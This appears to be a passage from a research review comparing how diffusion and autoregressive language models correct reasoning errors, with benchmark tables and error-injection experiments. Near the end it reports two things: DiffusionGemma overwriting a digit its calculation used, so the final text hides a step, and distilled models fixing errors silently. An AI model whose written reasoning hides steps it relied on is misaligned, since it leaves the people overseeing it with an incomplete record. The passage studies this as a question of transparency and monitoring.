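| Predicting only the operator | 79.1 | 40.8 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| Predicting only the cleaner chain | 80.6 | 40.3 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
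| Without the model's real failures | 83.1 | 43.6 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Without synthetic errors | 80.4 | 41.4 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| Without interpolated chains | 82.7 | 44.5 | 81.6 | 82.1 |

Training on answers alone produced 4.2 of the 7.6 points gained on GSM8K and 10.5 of the 12.1 points gained on MATH. Step-level training adds to the gains on all four tests, but the extra 1.6 points on MATH are about one standard error.

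Removing synthetic errors hurt GSM8K results the most, while removing the model's own failures hurt them less and made no clear difference on MATH. The pattern was the opposite with tokens, where random substitutions were a poor replacement for a model's own mistakes. This may be because SRD's synthetic errors are already plausible false statements and come with an exact record of what went wrong.

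### Extra rounds and finding the error

SRD beats the untrained model at every number of rounds Yang tried, from one to sixteen, and most of the gain comes in the first few. After that, accuracy levels off while computation keeps increasing, so a small number of rounds makes sense.

Many chains seem to have kept going through the revision loop after accuracy plateaued, since each additional round on MATH added roughly 125 to 160 tokens, even between the eighth and sixteenth. If so, the later edits either changed little or broke about as many answers as they fixed. Multi-pass Plaid and Sumi also stopped improving while their decoders kept running.

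Yang also planted one, two or three errors in correct chains and tested whether SRD could undo them. With three errors, it recovered the right answer in 77.0% of GSM8K problems and 84.6% of PIQA problems. The GSM8K rate is about twice the estimated repair rate for the model's own wrong answers, so planted errors are again easier to fix than natural ones. Performance fell more on MATH and code. Yang found that as the number of errors grew, the model could still name the type of error but had trouble locating it.

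*REWIND* (2026) also identifies choosing where to revise as the practical bottleneck. It returns an autoregressive model to a point where the model's uncertainty began to rise sharply, and the model regenerates everything after it. The method uses the start of the rise rather than the peak because the peak can come after a bad choice has already affected later steps.

That may hold only for models that can correct an error once it has been located, which LLaDA usually could not do on Sudoku.

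## Correcting an error by writing on instead of rewriting

An autoregressive model can't delete a step, but it can correct one in later text. If it has written "6 × 4 = 26" in the pen problem, it can continue with "Wait, 6 × 4 is 24" and subtract 5 from 24. The false equation stays in the context, but later steps don't have to use it. The case for in-place revision is stronger if models rarely recover this way.

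In the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, criticise the answer and revise it, all without outside feedback. The models struggled to fix their reasoning and often did worse after revising. The fall in GPT-4's score that Reitich reworked comes from this paper.

Both the models and the tests have changed since then. Jie Huang's team asked models to review their completed answers in a separate turn. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 check their work while they are still writing, and their developers encourage this with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

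### Planting errors in a model's reasoning

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested seven models in June 2025 as follows:

1. The model starts to solve a problem and stops after 100 tokens.
2. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, plants an error in this opening. It might move a decimal point, swap × for ÷, or change "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5".
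3. The first model continues from the altered text as if it had written it.
4. Llama 3.1 405B grades the result against the reference solution.

In a second version, every model continued from the same altered openings, which a different model had written. The table gives accuracy in percent. QwQ and R1 are the reasoning models.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error in own text | GSM8K, error in another model's text | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error in own text | MATH-500, error in another model's text |
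|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

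When the error was in their own text, the six models other than R1 lost an average of 62 points on GSM8K. R1 lost 7 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH-500. R1 is also by far the largest model, so its lead doesn't come from reasoning training alone. But QwQ recovered more often on GSM8K than two models with more than twice as many parameters, which suggests that reasoning training matters. QwQ's advantage disappeared when it continued another model's text. Silver and colleagues think its habit of checking depends on the style of the opening.

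The ordinary models corrected some errors too. In a problem about overtime pay, the planted text used a rate of 1.5 times the normal wage. Llama 3.3 70B multiplied by 1.5, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and redid the calculation. The question contained the information needed to correct the error, as it does for 6 × 4.

Silver and colleagues caution that errors written by a different model may be unusually easy to notice. Their experiment is good evidence that models can correct errors in left-to-right text, but weaker evidence about how often models correct their own.

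### Recovery depends on the error and the task

The results vary widely with how the experimenter makes the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* altered one step in correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, usually a number or an operator on GSM8K, and had the model continue. Only 3.9% of continuations reached a wrong answer because of the error. Yet in Silver and colleagues' test, the larger Gemma 2 27B kept only about an eighth of its accuracy on the same dataset. The first test's restriction to problems the model had already solved can't explain a gap this large. The type and position of the errors are more likely causes.

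Gemma 2 9B continued with the right values without mentioning the error in 94.5% of the GSM8K continuations and explicitly corrected it in 1.6%. Errors did more damage on harder tasks. On a multistep arithmetic task from BBH, the same kind of numerical error led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases. Errors spread less often in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on newer reasoning models in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They had GPT-5 write a false calculation for each question, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and placed it in the model's thinking, the long chain of thought that precedes its answer. They then checked the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer separately.

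Qwen3-4B corrected the planted error within its thinking on 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of MATH-500 problems. On another 20.1% of GSM8K and 10.8% of MATH-500 problems, its thinking ended on a wrong result but its final answer was right. In total it solved about 63% of GSM8K and 93% of the harder MATH-500, compared with 96% and 98% without planted errors. Silver and colleagues also found better recovery on MATH-500, possibly because its longer solutions leave more room to check an early mistake.

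When three models distilled from R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, recovered from an error, they almost always did so silently. On GSM8K, they gave the right answer after a wrong conclusion in 55% to 78% of cases but corrected the error in their thinking in under 6%. The models might have solved the problem again from the question, so Phan and colleagues repeated the test with the question hidden. Silent recovery still occurred, which they attribute to the models' ability to detect errors internally without putting this into words.

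Recovery was much rarer when the models made the mistakes themselves. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the four models' thinking ended on a wrong result in about 4% to 18% of cases, and the final answer corrected the error in only 5% to 11% of those cases. These figures exclude errors that the models caught earlier in their thinking.

Models without reasoning training also struggle to detect their own mistakes as they write. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a November study of four such models with about 15,000 chains of thought, found that the models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when they had the error's location. Similarly, LLaDA repaired few Sudoku puzzles when exactly the incorrect cells were reopened, so finding an error is not enough for either kind of model to correct it.

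A third option is to go back and resample, as *REWIND* does. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has an autoregressive model write its reasoning as separate thoughts, identify the first faulty one and resume from the last correct one. This removes the error from the context, as in-place revision does, but also discards every later thought. Accuracy rose by 15–31% when an oracle told the system whether its answer was right, so these gains are an upper limit for the method with an imperfect checker.

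### Training models to correct themselves

Training a model to review its work is more reliable than prompting it to do so. RISE fine-tunes a model on a series of attempts at the same problem, in which each wrong attempt is followed by a better one from the same model or a stronger one. The model therefore learns to write an improved answer with its own mistake still in the context.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts. Rewarding only correct answers tends to teach a model to give its best answer first and then repeat it, so SCoRe trains in two stages. The first improves the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The second rewards both attempts, and directly targets the repair and break rates by adding a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. In Yang's comparison, both methods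 raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K.

The errors in the training data matter here as they do for diffusion models. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted artificial errors into correct chains and trained models to write a correction after each one. The loss excluded the errors so the models would not learn to make them. Even on toy tasks, accuracy did not improve significantly. The models learned to fix the artificial errors reliably but not their own, even though the artificial errors covered the range of real mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' diffusion models were also trained on planted errors and failed to repair their own programs.

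A model can also correct an error by writing the whole solution again. Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.3 to 70 billion parameters to write several different chains of thought in one response (*Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs*). Accuracy rose, and they traced the gains to second chains that improved on the first.

### How the two routes differ

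| | Rewriting in place | Writing on |
|---|---|---|
| What later steps are based on | The corrected text, if the model has also updated everything that used the error | Text that contains both the error and the correction |
| The wrong text | Disappears | Stays visible |
| Length of the correction | Has to fit the available space, unless the model can insert and delete tokens | Unlimited |
| Cost | Extra passes over a whole block | One pass for each new token |
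| Can a reader see the mistake? | Only in saved drafts | Often, but models also correct silently |

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) compares the two ways of correcting an error. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by converting Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, to diffusion with uniform noise. It denoises 256 tokens at a time, so any token in that block can change. The researchers asked both models to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, reached −25 in its reasoning and added a correction at the end. DiffusionGemma's top guess was also −1 at first, then −15, and became −25 within five passes, so neither earlier guess appears in its final text.

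Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe a similar case. When the model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, its leading guess was 9 at the fourth pass and changed to 8 over the next three as the reasoning filled in. (400 is itself a square, so 9 would be right if the endpoints count.) In other cases the model kept a wrong early answer, which was common when a new answer would have shifted the tokens after it.

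If a draft is missing one token, a model that revises in place and can only replace tokens may have to change every token after the gap. *Beyond Replacement* addresses this with LED, a training method that gives a model two extra outputs, one that deletes a token and one that inserts a blank before it. During training, LED aligns the model's draft with the correct text and marks which tokens are extra and where one is missing. An autoregressive model doesn't need to insert or delete tokens, because it writes its corrections at the end.

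Writing on leaves the mistake in the context, where it can mislead later steps. Revising in place avoids this only if the model changes every step that depends on the mistake, and the experiments on old rationales suggest that this is hard.

Revising text in place can be faster than appending a correction. One DiffusionGemma pass covers 256 tokens and takes 3.2 times as long as a Gemma 4 pass, which writes one token, so a 20-token correction from Gemma 4 takes about as long as six extra DiffusionGemma passes. DiffusionGemma uses about 12 passes per block on average, and corrections made during those passes add no time. But each pass requires more computation, so autoregressive models process more text in total once a server handles about 32 requests at a time. Methods that rewrite whole steps with an autoregressive model, such as DiffCoT, don't have DiffusionGemma's speed advantage.

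A visible correction helps anyone checking how a model reached its answer, whereas diffusion can hide a step of the reasoning. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text omits a digit that the calculation needed.

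In broader tests of how much a second model can infer from the written reasoning, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues note that this may be partly because long answers span many blocks, which the model writes from left to right. Autoregressive text is also an incomplete record, since R1's distilled models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

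### Diffusion reasoning models in late 2026

The DiffusionGemma researchers compared several diffusion models with Gemma 4 on the same tests. DiffusionGemma appears twice in the table because it can also write left to right, one token at a time. Scores are percentages, with thinking turned on for models that have it. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and Putnam has university competition maths problems.

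| Test | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 26B | Mercury 2 | LLaDA2.1-flash 100B | Nemotron Diffusion 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 | 28.6 |
| Putnam | 67.4 | 74.7 | 81.0 | 73.6 | – | 45.8 |
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 45.0 | – |
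| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 | 375 | 49 |

The best diffusion models are nearly as accurate as a good autoregressive model of moderate size, and much faster. Mercury 2, a commercial model from Inception, beat Gemma 4 on AIME and LiveCodeBench but trailed it on GPQA and Putnam. The speeds are only roughly comparable because the models ran on different hardware. The test settings probably didn't suit LLaDA2.1-flash, which scored 45.0% on GSM8K, since Yao measured close to 90% for a much smaller model in the same family.

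Ant Group released a newer model, LLaDA2.2, in July 2026. Yicai's *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026), a Chinese business news report, describes it as able to correct errors while acting as an agent. LLaDA2.2 uses the same insertion and deletion edits as LED, along with reinforcement learning.

Inception released Mercury 3 in October. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks while generating over 1,000 tokens per second, four to eight times their speed. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports that it also beat Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash. These rivals are built for speed, so the results show that diffusion can compete with fast autoregressive models but not that it matches the strongest ones. Mercury 3 is also more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, so scale probably explains much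 of its progress.

### Isolating the effect of revision

None of these comparisons separates the effect of revision from the effects of scale, data and training. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 share an architecture and starting weights, but the conversion to diffusion changed a lot. The DiffusionGemma researchers attribute its lower scores to a short fine-tuning phase, reinforcement learning aimed at speed, and design choices inherited from an autoregressive model. DiffusionGemma also writes about 4,000 tokens per answer, compared with 7,200 for Gemma 4, so it loses some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

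DiffusionGemma's two modes, which use identical weights, are the closest thing to a controlled test. Only the diffusion mode can revise, yet the left-to-right mode scored higher on 19 of 20 benchmarks with thinking turned on. Without thinking, the gap was smaller, and diffusion led on LiveCodeBench, 60.6% to 58.3%. In this model, the ability to revise doesn't make up for what parallel generation loses. The modes also differ in tokens written per pass and answer length, so the result doesn't show that revision itself is harmful. An experimenter could measure the effect of revision by running the diffusion mode with the same number of passes while blocking changes to settled tokens. Schiff and colleagues made a similar comparison with ProSeCo, where correction added little on GSM8K.

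*Beyond Replacement* trained the same 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 base model on the same data with and without LED. Both versions could replace tokens, but only the LED version could also insert and delete them. The LED version averaged 57.1 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 54.9 for the other, and filled more tokens per pass. The gains were largest on logic puzzles and code, with LiveCodeBench rising from 13.9% to 24.3%. Scores fell slightly on all three maths tests, including AIME 2025, where the drop from 30.0% to 24.0% amounts to about two problems out of 30.

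In another test, the decoder filled every blank in a block at once and relied on editing to fix the result. LED raised the average from 27.5 to 47.2, so it repairs many of the errors in a rough draft, but the model without LED reached 54.9 by filling in tokens more cautiously.
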